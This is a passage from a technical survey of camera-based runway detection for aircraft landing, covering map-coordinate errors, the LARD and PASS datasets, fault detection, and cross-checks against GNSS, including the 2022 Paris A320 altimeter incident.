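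The pair would also help reveal a wrong runway width, provided the pair's map position is right. In the running example at 1,000 m, with the orientation unknown, adding the pair would increase the residual caused by a 10% width error from 2.9 to about 7, which is above the threshold of 5.8 for six spare measurements.

This benefit depends on where the marking's coordinates come from. If a supplier drew the markings relative to a wrong runway outline, both would contain the same error, and the residual would not show it. A separate survey of the markings would provide better evidence. The standard dimensions of markings could also serve as a separate length scale, if the markings at that airport follow the standard.

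Survey accuracy is the main obstacle, since ICAO's catalogue sets no accuracy requirement for runway markings. EUROCONTROL's example states an accuracy of 1 m. With the simulated camera, a sideways error of that size shifts the predicted image position of a marking 1,300 m away by 5.7 pixels. The simulation assumes errors of one pixel, so markings surveyed to only 1 m would not give the full improvement seen in the simulation.

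An airport may also repaint a marking in a new place or pattern without moving the pavement. The mapped runway corners would then still be correct, but the mapped marking would be wrong. A residual could reveal the error if enough other keypoints were available. Markings also cluster near the two ends of the runway, so the study's formula for the benefit of extra keypoints, which assumes that they span the runway, may not apply.

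### Adding the map's error to the calculation

The weighted formula accounts only for the network's errors. An engineer can include survey errors by replacing the keypoint covariance with

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma + G M G^{\mathsf T},$$

where $M$ is the covariance of the map coordinates in square metres and $G$ gives the change in each predicted pixel position per metre of map error.

If a survey is accurate to 1 m in each direction with 95% probability, the standard deviation is about half a metre. In the running example, a sideways error of half a metre at a near corner is 0.7 pixels at 3,700 m, 2.6 pixels at 1,000 m and 5.1 pixels at 500 m. The map's error is therefore smaller than the network's one-pixel error at 3,700 m, but larger at the two closer distances. A system that accounted only for the network's error at 1,000 m would give the near corners too much weight and report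 too small an uncertainty.

The off-diagonal entries of $M$ describe errors that corners share. Without them, the calculation averages shared errors as if they were independent, and the stated uncertainty keeps shrinking with every added keypoint. The fault test also becomes less sensitive, because it tolerates disagreements that a shared error cannot cause.

A map error also stays the same from one image to the next. If a Kalman filter treats it as independent noise in each image, the filter's calculated uncertainty will shrink within a few seconds, but the error will remain. The filter could instead include the map's offset as an unknown constant, which would stay uncertain until another source of position helped to determine it.

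These corrections are small compared with a protection level of 32 m if the errors are within the one-metre standard. Wrong widths, displaced thresholds and mixed height references are more serious. Enlarging $M$ enough to cover them would make the fault test too weak to be useful, so they need separate checks.

### How far to trust the network's stated uncertainty

Both terms of the protection level are proportional to the size of the pixel errors. If the network reports half the true standard deviation, the protection level is half as large as it should be. The fault test also raises more false alarms, because ordinary errors look too large.

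Klushyn and colleagues train extra output layers for an existing keypoint network to estimate a two-by-two covariance for each corner from the image, without changing the network's predictions. They then multiply each covariance by a constant fitted on separate images. On Airbus's landing data, the regions that these scaled covariances predicted would contain a given share of the true corners contained nearly that share.

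They checked this at probabilities from 1% to 99%. The fault test depends on much rarer errors, since its threshold corresponds to one false alarm in 100,000. Errors can fit a normal distribution well over the middle 99% and still include far more large errors than it predicts. The same method's errors had such heavy tails on photographs of people, although they were closer to normal on runway corners. Confirming the fit at one in 100,000 would require a very large number of independent images.

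The covariance was less accurate in metres than in pixels for two reasons. One was camera calibration errors. The other was that the runway covers few pixels at long range, so small errors grow nonlinearly, which the standard approximation does not capture.

On a foggy approach to Charlotte, in conditions unlike the training data, the network failed in several images, and its covariances did not consistently increase. The map still supplies the right geometry, but PnP then combines accurate coordinates with inaccurate pixel positions and a misleadingly small uncertainty. Even with a surveyed runway, the network therefore still needs training images that match the conditions of the flight.

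The Airbus system can also discard corners with large covariances. This protects the position estimate from bad measurements, but it can disable the fault test. If only three corners remain and the orientation is unknown, they provide six measurements for six unknowns. The residual is then zero whatever the error, so it is not evidence of agreement.

### Using the runway's edges when its corners leave the image

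*Keyline Detection with YOLO* trains a network to predict the runway's four corners and five lines: its left and right edges, its two ends and its centreline. The lines help make up for corners lost late in the approach, because a line can remain measurable when only part of it is visible.

The test used 683 images from ten airports absent from the training and validation data. A pose calculation requires at least three features, and the table shows how often the network located that many accurately enough.

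| Features used | Images with at least three accurate features |
|---|---|
| Corners only | 71.3% |
| Lines only | 98.8% |
| Corners and lines | 99.3% |

The lines help mainly because they are visible more often than the corners. Only 77.7% of the images contained three visible corners, while every image contained at least three visible lines. Adding the lines to the network left its corner accuracy almost unchanged and increased the computing time by only 0.1 milliseconds.

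These figures count features, and the study did not test pose accuracy. Three lines are also not always enough. The left edge, right edge and centreline look the same wherever the aircraft is along the runway, so they give no distance to the threshold. The system needs at least one feature that crosses the runway or marks a point along it.

The same property makes the side edges useful for checking the map. An error in the map's runway length, or in the threshold's position along the runway, does not change the predicted side lines, so the system could use the side edges to keep its sideways guidance independent of such errors. The height and sideways offset it calculates from the edges would still depend on the stored width.

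Lines also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Four corners and five lines give 18 measurements, 12 more than are needed to estimate the pose. But software usually calculates the mapped lines from the mapped corners, so they share the same map errors. A network that mistakes the edge of a shoulder for the runway's edge will probably misplace both the line and its corners in the image. Treating all 18 measurements as independent would make the protection level too small.

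The centreline could help reveal an error in the runway's outline, because an airport mapping database stores it as a separate feature that may not share the error. If one near corner is 5 m too far out, the midpoint of the stored threshold corners is 2.5 m off the centreline, or about 3.4 pixels at 3,700 m. With an ARINC 424 record, software would derive both edges and the centreline from the same threshold points, so comparing them could not reveal an error in those points.

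## Training data made from runway coordinates, and airports outside it

The systems described so far use runway coordinates to help interpret images during the approach. Developers can also use the coordinates to label the images that train and test the network. A label is the correct answer for one image, here the pixel positions of the runway's corners. Marking corners by hand is slow, but software can calculate their pixel positions for any number of images from the runway's coordinates and the camera's position and orientation.

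### How LARD turns coordinates into labels

Several of the studies above use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset from 2023. Its generator starts from a file with the latitude, longitude and altitude of each runway corner. Ducoffe and colleagues knew of no open database of these corners, so someone has to mark them once for each runway, for instance in Google Earth.

The software then chooses camera poses within an approach cone, a set of limits on where an aircraft might be during a landing. The aircraft is between 150 m and 5.6 km from the aiming point, up to 4° to either side of the centreline, and on a path between 2.2° and 3.8° steep. Its nose points up to 8° down and up to 10° to either side, and it may roll by up to 10°. The software draws most poses from near the middle of each range. Taken literally, the 150 m minimum puts the closest poses past the threshold,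 with two of the runway's corners behind the camera. LARD 2.0, the successor by Bougacha and colleagues, stops 280 m before the threshold.

Google Earth Studio, a tool for animating Google's satellite imagery, renders the view from each pose. Finally, the software projects the stored corners into the image. For the example approach, the label would be the four pixel positions in the first worked example, and the box around them would be 61 pixels wide and 127 high.

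| Dataset | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| LARD | 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports | 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 other airports; 103 real images of 38 runways at 36 airports |
| LARD 2.0 | About half of 260 airports | The other half |

Ducoffe and colleagues report 2,221 synthetic test images, but their stated total of 2,315 test images, 103 of them real, implies 2,212. The real images come from videos of landings, and people marked the runway corners by hand. Five of the runways in the real images also appear in the training set, so a score on all 103 images does not measure performance only on unfamiliar runways.

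LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images of some 980 runways, taken from three satellite imagery services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 with poor imagery. They planned 30 images per runway from each source, but discarded about a quarter of them for faults such as missing markings or implausible bumps in the runway. The dataset therefore provides little information about small airports or runways whose markings are hard to see.

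### PASS and its independent reference

LARD consists of separate images, so it cannot show how a navigation error grows during an approach. Zhu and colleagues built PASS, a simulator that produces continuous sequences from two cameras and simulated inertial sensors. They list six runways, at Los Angeles, Shanghai, Abu Dhabi, Innsbruck, Nice and Mykonos, with widths from 30 to 61 m.

The simulator generates both the inertial measurements and the images from one prescribed flight path, so it can project the true runway corners into every image. The distance between a detected corner and the projected one directly measures the detector's error. Developers of integrity methods need many such measurements, sorted by weather, distance and airport, to learn how large an error they must allow for.

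Zhu and colleagues tested whether existing software could use the data by running two camera-and-inertial navigation programs on data from three airports, without a runway map. The programs started from the exact position, and after 30 seconds their average errors ranged from 3 to 41 m. Zhu and colleagues plan to release the dataset on publication. It mainly covers straight approaches, and they say it cannot replace validation on real flights.

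### When the coordinates do not match the picture

The projection formula is exact, but a label is only as accurate as the coordinates that go into it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) checks LARD against the data requirements of emerging certification standards. An ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system should work. The paper concludes that automatic projection "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy".

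That conclusion is reasonable if someone marked the corners in the same imagery that the generator renders. If Google's imagery puts a runway 5 m too far east, the marked corners are shifted by the same amount, so the labels still fit the picture. The conclusion fails when the coordinates and the images come from different places, as Bougacha and colleagues discovered when they extended LARD to five image sources.

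Bougacha and colleagues began with runway coordinates from OurAirports, an open database. The corners were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more where an airport had repainted its markings or the imagery was misaligned. Coordinates that fitted one image source often did not fit another. They considered a label unusable if a corner was off by a few metres.

Their images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. A sideways error of 3 m is then less than half a pixel at 6,000 m but 9.5 pixels at 280 m. The damage depends on the task. Detection tests usually score a box by its overlap with the label, defined as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For a 45 m wide runway seen from its centreline, a label that is $s$ metres to one side reduces the overlap of a perfect detection to

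$$\frac{45 - s}{45 + s}.$$

An error of 3 m gives an overlap of 0.88, which passes most tests. If the threshold is 0.7, an error of more than 8 m makes a perfect detection count as both a false detection and a missed runway.

To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above each threshold, looking straight down, and rendered an image from each source. They reviewed the images by hand and removed runways that were not clearly visible. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images then found the threshold stripes, whose lower corners mark the end of the runway. Because they knew the camera's position and height, they could convert the corners' pixel positions into latitude and longitude.

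The result is a separate set of runway coordinates for each image source. Bougacha and colleagues describe these as highly accurate but give no measured error. The corrected coordinates match the runway's position in the images rather than on the ground, so they are unsuitable for an aircraft's database.

The effect of wrong labels on training depends on whether the error has a fixed compass direction or a fixed position relative to the runway. Suppose an image source shifts everything 5 m east. The labels are then too far right on a northbound approach and too far left on a southbound one. The images don't show which way is north, so unless the network memorises individual airports, its corner predictions become less precise but not consistently offset. If the coordinates instead mark the outer edge of the shoulder at every airport, the error looks the same in every image, and the network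 will learn it.

### One coordinate source for training, testing and flight

An error that is the same at every airport is the hardest to find, because it can affect the labels, the test and the in-flight check together. For example, a coordinate source might store the start of the pavement as the threshold, even at runways where the real threshold lies farther along.

Developers label their training images from this source, so the network learns to mark the start of the pavement. The test images come from other airports, but their labels come from the same source, so the network gets a high score. The aircraft's database also comes from this source, so in flight the predicted corners match the detected ones and the residuals are small. Even a comparison with GNSS reveals no error, because the start of the pavement is at the stored coordinates.

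The error arises when those coordinates don't mark the real threshold. If the real threshold is 300 m farther along the runway, an aiming point calculated 300 m beyond the stored threshold lies on the real one. An aircraft on a 3° path to that point would be about 16 m too low throughout the approach. Training and test data from the same source share this error, so adding more test airports from that source would not reveal it.

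A mistake at a single airport is easier to catch. If the source places only one runway 20 m too far east, a network trained elsewhere should still mark the real pavement. The resulting 27-pixel mismatch at 3,700 m is a useful warning if the aircraft's pose is accurate enough. But if that airport was in the training set, the network may have memorised the wrong position relative to nearby buildings or taxiways.

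The remedy is to label some test images without using the coordinates. LARD's 103 real images qualify because people marked the corners by eye. But there are few of these images, and the people marking them need a clear rule for displaced thresholds and shoulders, or they could repeat the same mistake. Developers should also record where each set of coordinates came from, since two databases with different names may both copy the same published value.

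### What a map can replace at an unfamiliar airport

A map provides the runway's location, direction and size, so the network doesn't have to learn them from images of that airport. Cappi and colleagues note that a detector without further support can hardly choose the right runway among parallel ones, and they limited their task to one runway partly for that reason. With a map, the system can choose the right runway if the navigation errors are small enough.

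The network still has to recognise the runway's surface. Cappi and colleagues sort the visible features by how much a detector ought to rely on them. The runway's four-sided shape, clear border and main markings are essential. A control tower or parallel taxiways may support a detection, but their absence should not prevent one. The colour of the vegetation and nearby mountains or water should have no effect. A network that relies on these will have trouble at a new airport, even if the coordinates are accurate.

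At long range, runway markings are too small to see, and Cappi and colleagues point out that a stretch of motorway may then have the same essential features as a runway. A map can rule out a motorway several kilometres from the predicted position, but it doesn't make a distant runway easier to recognise in the image.

An experiment by Bougacha and colleagues separates the effects of appearance and geography fairly well. They trained one detector on each of the five image sources and tested every detector on all five, using airports outside the training half. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on the others. The airports were equally unfamiliar in each test, so the difference came mainly from how the simulator draws surfaces, buildings and light. A detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. Such variety addresses the cause of a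 network's trouble with unfamiliar surfaces, whereas a map only limits where the network can make errors.

### How a map can hide weak visual evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much of an answer comes from the map and how much from the image. Let $R$ mean that the runway is in a particular region of the image, and let $E$ be what the detector finds there. The likelihood ratio is

$$L = \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \text{not } R)},$$

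which compares how often the detector produces this result when the runway is there and when it is not. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability $p$ becomes $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{odds after the image} = L \times \text{odds before the image}.$$

Suppose a weak detection has a likelihood ratio of 20. Without a map, the probability that the runway is in a given small region may be 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. The detection raises the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of 0.17. With a map and a good pose estimate, the starting probability may be 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The same detection raises the odds to 180 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

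| Result from the image | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 20 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Very weak detection | 2 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative image | 1 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Evidence against a runway | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.31 |

If fog makes the image uninformative, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a runway stays at 0.9. A system that reports a runway whenever the probability exceeds 0.8 would still report one, based on the map alone.

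The table also shows why a map can make a network seem to generalise better than it does. Suppose the detector's likelihood ratio is 20 at the training airports but only 2 at a new one. Without a map, the probability falls from 0.17 to 0.02, which makes the problem obvious. With a map, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, so the combined output looks almost as good even though the detector has lost most of its ability to tell a runway from its surroundings. If the map or the pose is then wrong, the camera is unlikely to reveal the error.

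A system should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately from the combined probability. The combined probability can reasonably be used to decide where to look next. The cross-check should use only the likelihood ratio, because a probability that already includes the map would match the map even when fog hides the runway. A navigation filter that combines this probability with the map would also count the map's information twice.

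To get a likelihood ratio from a network's confidence score, developers would have to measure how often that score occurs in regions with a runway and in similar regions without one. The score itself is not this ratio. A network trained on LARD's first version, for example, is given no approach images without a runway, because every image in that dataset contains a labelled one. Developers would need to measure the ratio at airports outside the training set, since a ratio from familiar airports may be too high. They also can't multiply the ratios from successive images as if each were new evidence, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical.

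### What tests at withheld airports have measured

No published experiment appears to compare the same detector with and without a map prior at airports withheld from training. Daedalean's flights to unseen runways did not include a comparison without the database. The tests on LARD show how detectors perform without a map, but the results depend heavily on the scoring method.

Zouzou and colleagues report average precision of 99.5 and 99.0 out of 100 for their two detectors on validation images, and 96.9 and 98.1 on test images. This small drop may not measure the loss at unfamiliar airports, because the validation images come from LARD's training part and they do not say whether they kept the validation airports out of training. With a random split, each validation runway would also appear in hundreds of training images.

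*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* divides the training images by runway to prevent this, but that may not be enough. LARD's first version covers airports with one runway but counts about two runways per airport, presumably one for each landing direction. Dividing by runway can therefore put the two directions of the same pavement in different sets, and only dividing by airport rules this out.

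The study's small detector scored much lower on the 79 unseen test runways. With a required overlap of 0.7, it found 78% of them, and 87% of its detections were correct. The study counts about 20% of the images as containing an error, which is slightly inconsistent because each image contains one runway and the detector missed 22% of them. Some of the misses may be boxes that are in the right place but fit too loosely, and a search gate would not tighten them.

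One of the study's safety monitors comes close to testing the use of a map. It rejects images taken outside the approach cone, based on the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Calculating these in flight would require both navigation and runway coordinates. The monitor rejected 20.5% of the test images. The detector had made an error in 22% of the rejected images, compared with 20% of all images, so the monitor was hardly better than rejecting images at random. This result does not count against a map prior, because the monitor never predicted where the runway should appear in the image.

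### An experiment to measure the benefit of a map

LARD 2.0 already has the necessary poses, coordinates and division by airport. A team could set aside some of the training airports to choose the thresholds and the size of the gate, train one detector on the rest, and test the same weights in four ways:

- the whole image without a map;
- the whole image, with a gate applied to the detections;
- a crop around the predicted runway;
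- the map's prediction alone, without looking at the image.

The fourth version shows how high a score the system could get by repeating the map. To compare the first three versions fairly, the team should set their thresholds so that each produces the same rate of false detections at the airports set aside, and then count the runways each one misses.

The test also needs new images from the training airports. Suppose the detector misses 5% of runways at those airports and 20% at withheld ones, and a map reduces these rates to 3% and 18%. The map has helped, but the gap is still 15 percentage points. If the rates instead fell to 3% and 6%, the map would have reduced the detector's dependence on the training airports.

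All of this would be too easy with a perfect pose and map. The team should add errors to both without changing the images, as Zhu and colleagues do with their map prior fault. The table lists possible errors and their effect in a LARD 2.0 image taken 3,000 m from the threshold, where a 45 m wide runway is 13 pixels across.

| Error added | Shift of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 0.5° or 2° | 8 or 31 pixels sideways |
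| Aircraft position wrong by 10 m or 30 m sideways | 3 or 9 pixels sideways |
| Stored runway 20 m or 100 m to one side | 6 or 30 pixels sideways |
| Stored threshold 300 m too early | 6 pixels down |
| Stored runway moved to open ground | Prediction contains no runway |

The open-ground case matters most for safety because the correct answer is that no runway is present. Images with the runway hidden by fog would test whether the system reports that the runway is not visible. In both cases, the team should record the visual evidence separately from the combined answer.

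The results should list misses, false detections and detections of the wrong runway separately, for each distance and each added error. A tighter gate reduces false detections but causes more misses, and a single accuracy figure would hide this. People should label the test images by hand, so that predictions made with the map are not checked against labels made from the same map.

The team should calculate the uncertainty from the number of airports, since thousands of images of the same runway are not independent tests. LARD 2.0 has about 130 test airports. Even if a system worked at all of them, the true failure rate at similar airports could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence.

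## Checking the camera against the navigation system

A sideways shift of the whole stored runway leaves no residual in the image, so detecting it requires a position that does not depend on the stored coordinates, most obviously from GNSS. The same comparison with the camera can also reveal a false GNSS position.

### A patented check on the decision to land

*Computer Vision Systems and Methods for Aiding Landing Decision* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that helps a pilot decide whether to land or to go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away. The aerospace company Honeywell International applied for the patent (US application 2022/0234752), and the US Patent and Trademark Office granted it on 25 October 2022 as patent 11,479,365. The first claim of the granted patent includes the cross-check between the camera and the navigation system. The patent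 describes a design and contains no flight tests or measured errors.

A detector finds the runway in the image, and edge detection locates three or four of its corners. The software takes the runway's coordinates from an airport database and calculates the aircraft's position. The formula printed for this step requires inverting a column of three coordinates, which has no inverse, so a real system would need perspective-n-point (PnP) or a similar method.

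The software then compares the position with the planned approach. If $X$ is the aircraft's sideways position, $Y$ its distance along the approach, $Z$ its height and $\theta$ the glide slope angle, the deviations are

$$D_{\text{side}} = X - X_{\text{plan}}, \qquad D_{\text{height}} = Z - Y\tan\theta.$$

If either deviation exceeds a limit, the system advises a go-around.

The cross-check compares the position estimated from the camera, and optionally the speed, with reference values from GPS, inertial sensors or both. If the values differ too much, the system warns the pilot and stops assessing the approach, leaving the pilot to decide without it. The table gives the patent's example limits. On a Category I approach, the pilot must see the runway by a height of at least 200 feet (60 m), while Categories II and III allow lower heights.

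| Quantity | Go-around limit, Cat. I | Go-around limit, Cat. II/III | Cross-check limit, Cat. I | Cross-check limit, Cat. II/III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 40 m | 17 m | 20 m | 15 m |
| Height | 10 m | 5.3 m | 5 m | 2 m |
| Distance along the runway | None | None | 20 m | 15 m |
| Horizontal speed, each direction | None | None | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Vertical speed | None | None | 2.5 m/s | 1 m/s |

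The two kinds of limit add up. On a Category II approach, the camera's position estimate could be wrong by 15 m and still pass the cross-check, and the aircraft could appear 17 m off the planned path and still pass the go-around test. The system could therefore approve an aircraft 32 m from the centreline, although a 45 m wide runway extends only 22.5 m to either side.

The fixed 20 m limit on distance suits only the last part of the approach. The patent's example camera has a 50 mm lens, a sensor 36 mm wide and an image 1,920 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of about 2,670 pixels. At a height of 60 m, about 845 m before the threshold, a one-pixel error in the apparent width of a 45 m runway changes the calculated distance by 6 m. At 3,700 m before the threshold, the same error changes it by 114 m. Chen and colleagues suggest starting the process below 1,000 feet, which is about 5.5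 km before the threshold on a 3° path. A 20 m limit would cause frequent false alarms there, so the limit should depend on distance, as the size of a search gate does.

### Why a disagreement does not identify the fault

Suppose the stored runway is $m$ metres too far right, the GNSS position is $g$ metres too far right, and the detector has found an object $d$ metres to the right of the real runway. Ignoring noise, the camera's position differs from the GNSS position by

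$$\Delta = m - d - g.$$

A difference between the camera and GNSS positions can come from an error in the map, the runway detector or the GNSS position, and the comparison alone cannot show which. For example, if the camera places the aircraft 100 m to the left of the GNSS position, the stored runway position may be 100 m too far left, the detector may have detected a taxiway 100 m to the right of the runway instead, or the GNSS position may be 100 m too far right.

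The best response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If GNSS is wrong, the pilot should trust the camera, but if the detector has found a taxiway, the pilot should trust GNSS. If the map is wrong, GNSS gives the correct position on the Earth and the camera gives the correct position relative to the visible runway. The danger is then the planned path, which software calculated from the wrong coordinates. Honeywell's design stops the camera's assessment in all three cases, although the camera has found the wrong object only in the second.

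More comparisons can narrow down the cause. The table applies when the errors are large enough to notice and the airport has an ILS, which shows the aircraft's offset from the real centreline without using GNSS or stored coordinates.

| Fault | Camera and GNSS | GNSS and inertial | Camera and ILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored runway 100 m to one side | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| GNSS position jumps by 100 m | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
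| GNSS position drifts slowly by 100 m | Disagree | May agree | Agree |
| Detector finds a parallel runway | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

The second and third comparisons together can distinguish most of the causes, but a slow GNSS drift may look exactly like a wrong map. The last column is also missing at airports without an ILS, where a camera is most useful.

The cross-check can also miss a GPS error if that error makes the software choose the wrong runway. In some versions of Honeywell's design, the software picks the runway from the aircraft's GPS position and heading. Suppose an aircraft is approaching the left of two parallel runways 230 m apart, and a false GPS position places it 230 m too far right. The software loads the coordinates of the right-hand runway. The camera image shows the left-hand runway straight ahead, so the position calculated from the image and the wrong coordinates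 is also 230 m too far right. The cross-check passes because the false GPS position has affected both sources, which makes it a common-mode error. The patent also allows the software to take the runway from the flight plan or the pilot, which avoids this problem.

### How large an error the comparison can catch

The alarm threshold has to allow for ordinary errors in both sources. For illustration, let the sideways error have a standard deviation of 8 m for the camera and 3 m for GNSS. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the difference is

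$$\sigma_\Delta = \sqrt{8^2 + 3^2} \approx 8.5 \text{ m}.$$

A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 per independent test requires a threshold of 4.42 standard deviations, or about 38 m. An error must reach about 64 m, another 3.09 standard deviations above the threshold, to be caught 99.9% of the time.

| Sideways error | Chance of an alarm in one test |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 2% |
| 30 m | 18% |
| 38 m | 50% |
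| 64 m | 99.9% |
| 230 m | Practically 100% |

The check reliably catches a detector that has found the wrong runway when that runway is parallel and 230 m away. It usually misses a 30 m error, so it would probably miss a database error like the one at Kathmandu in 2015.

Lowering the threshold is not enough, because with the same errors the patent's 20 m limit would cause a false alarm in about one test in 50. Reducing that rate to one in 100,000 with a 20 m limit would require a camera standard deviation of no more than 3.4 m. The 5 m height limit is more demanding, because it allows a combined standard deviation of only 1.1 m for the camera and the reference.

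Averaging over several images reduces only the errors that change from one image to the next. If 6 m of the camera's 8 m error is a bias that lasts the whole approach, and the GNSS error also changes slowly, even an average over many images would have a standard deviation of 6.7 m and need a threshold of about 30 m.

Averaging over many flights could be more useful for finding map errors. A misplaced stored runway produces the same offset between the camera and the navigation system on every approach, while most GNSS errors differ between flights. If the errors were independent from flight to flight, the average offset over 25 approaches would have a standard deviation of 1.7 m, so a 20 m map error would be obvious. An airline would need to record the offsets even when no alarm occurred. It would also need to check that the detector wasn't making the same mistake at that runway every time.

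### Jammed and false satellite signals

Interference with satellite signals can affect the cross-check. Jamming drowns out the signals, leaving the receiver without a position, while spoofing imitates them, so the receiver reports a false position.

During jamming, the system can compare the camera with inertial navigation. Once the inertial error reaches a standard deviation of 30 m, the threshold rises from 38 m to 137 m. An error must then be about 233 m for the check to catch it 99.9% of the time. The check would still detect almost every time that the camera had mistaken a parallel runway 230 m away for the correct one, but it would miss most map errors.

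Spoofing is harder to handle if the false position moves slowly. Suppose the reported position drifts sideways by 1 m per second, starting when the aircraft is 3,700 m from the threshold, and the autopilot keeps the reported position on the centreline. At 70 m per second, the aircraft reaches the threshold after 53 seconds. A single test has an even chance of raising an alarm when the drift reaches 38 m. By then the aircraft is about 1,040 m from the threshold and 70 m above it, and is already outside the line of the runway's edge.

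Repeating the test could trigger an alarm earlier if the errors were independent from one test to the next. The inertial system may not help. Navigation software often uses GNSS to correct inertial drift, so it can follow a slow, false movement in the GNSS position.

The camera also cannot reveal a false position if the system uses that position to set a narrow search gate, because the system may then reject the real runway before the cross-check begins.

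### Alerts that compare a position with a database

Certified systems already check an aircraft's position against stored data without a camera. Runway awareness systems compare GPS position and heading with a runway database and announce, for example, which runway the aircraft is lined up with. A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and height with stored terrain data and warns if it is in danger of hitting the ground.

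These systems check the aircraft's path and assume that the position and the database are correct. A runway announcement can alert a pilot who has lined up with the wrong runway. But if the database places the runway 30 m to one side of its true position, the announcement will probably still name the right runway, and the pilot won't learn of the error. A camera adds a measurement of the real runway.

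False satellite signals can also mislead a terrain warning system. The system may warn of ground that is not there if the false position is near a mountain, or miss a real mountain if the false position is over a plain. A radio altimeter provides separate evidence because it measures height above the ground by timing a reflected radio signal.

A terrain warning system must also stay silent when an aircraft flies low near a runway, or it would sound during every landing. This makes it less useful for catching height errors late in an approach.

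### The wrong altimeter setting near Paris

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 with 178 people on board came within about 2 m of the ground on its approach to Paris-Charles de Gaulle, 1.7 km before the runway threshold. *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), by France's air safety investigators, BEA, explains how a wrong altimeter setting led to this.

A barometric altimeter converts air pressure to altitude, using a reference pressure that the pilots enter. A controller gave the crew a reference pressure of 1,011 hectopascals instead of 1,001, so their altimeters read about 280 feet (85 m) too high. The ILS was out of service, and the crew were flying a satellite approach that used barometric altitude for vertical guidance. The aircraft flew parallel to the correct path but 85 m below it, in a rain shower that severely reduced visibility.

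The pilots could not see the runway at the indicated altitude where they had to see it to continue the landing, so they went around. The aircraft reached its lowest point during the go-around. The crew told BEA that they had not known how close they were to the ground.

Several comparisons failed to reveal the error:

- The airline's manual required pilots to check that their altitude readings differed by no more than 100 feet, but altimeters with the same wrong setting agree with each other.
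- A ground-based warning system alerted the control tower. The controller passed the warning on several seconds later in the wrong words, and the crew did not hear it.
- The terrain warning system on board stayed silent, as its designers intended in that situation. A catalogue entry for BEA's *Final report, A320 (9H-EMU), vicinity Paris CDG France, 23 May 2022* (2024) attributes the silence to an outdated software version that regulators had not required the airline to replace.

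The radio altimeter was unaffected because it does not use the pressure setting, and the altitude display showed evidence of the error. A red strip, positioned using the radio altimeter, marked the ground, and a blue line marked the airport's elevation. Over flat ground before the runway, the top of the strip should line up with the blue line. With the wrong setting, they would have been about 280 feet apart on the scale. However, BEA found that the aircraft's instruments were not designed to detect this kind of error.

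Software could make that comparison automatically with a terrain model. It would subtract the stored ground height from the barometric altitude and check the result against the radio altimeter reading. An 85 m difference should stand out even if the terrain data is accurate only to 30 m. FlightGlobal reports that BEA believes the widespread use of ILS approaches had hidden how vulnerable aircraft were to wrong pressure settings.

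A runway camera would probably not have helped on the first approach, because the rain hid the runway. On the second approach, the crew used the same wrong setting but saw the ground from more than 600 feet, corrected the path and landed safely. A camera might have measured the error then. In the running example, if the aircraft were 85 m too low, the threshold would appear 115 pixels higher in the image than predicted from the barometric height, and the runway would be 75 pixels tall instead of 127. The change in shape would rule out a pitch error.

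Honeywell's design could have advised a go-around, since the camera's height would have been 85 m below the planned path. If the cross-check used GPS height, the camera and the reference would agree, and the advice would remain available. But if it used the barometric altimeter, the 85 m difference would exceed the 5 m limit, and the system would stop a correct assessment.

### Drawing the stored runway over a camera image

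With some cockpit displays, the pilot has to compare the camera image with the navigation system's estimate. Synthetic vision uses a database to draw the terrain and runway as they should look from the aircraft's estimated position. Combined vision adds the image from an infrared camera. AIN's *Honeywell Seeks FAA Landing Credit for Combined Vision System* (2011) describes a design that colours the infrared image to distinguish it from the synthetic one.

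Synthetic vision guidance systems that monitor navigation performance allow minimums of 150 feet instead of 200 on approved Category I approaches, according to *A Glimpse of the Future*, Lesko's report for the airline pilots' union ALPA. However, monitoring the aircraft's position does not reveal a wrong runway coordinate, because the display would draw the runway in the wrong place even if the measured aircraft position were perfect.

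Adding the camera image lets a pilot see some map errors. On a display 20 cm wide that covers 40° of view, an error of 230 m at a distance of 3,700 m would separate the real and synthetic runways by 18 mm. An error of 30 m would separate them by only 2.3 mm, about as much as a half-degree error in heading would. The pilot would also have to notice the difference while flying the approach. In thick fog the infrared camera may not show the runway, leaving only the synthetic one, which looks equally clear whether or not its coordinates are right.

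### Matching the view to stored images

A database can also hold pictures of the approach instead of coordinates. Moore, Schubert and colleagues tested this at NASA as a way to recognise which runway an aircraft is approaching, in *Machine Vision Identification of Airport Runways With Visible and Infrared Videos* (2016). *Machine Vision for Airport Runway Identification*, a set of slides by Schubert, Moore and colleagues on an earlier version of the study, cites an FAA count of more than 500 incidents involving incorrect runways since 1999, none of which caused injuries or deaths.

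The NASA team had 19 visible-light or infrared videos of approaches to nine runways, counting the two directions of one runway at Hampton, Virginia, separately. They chose 85 locations, about one for each nautical mile of approach. For each location, they cut out up to four reference pictures, usually of the runway, the landscape on either side and a wider view.

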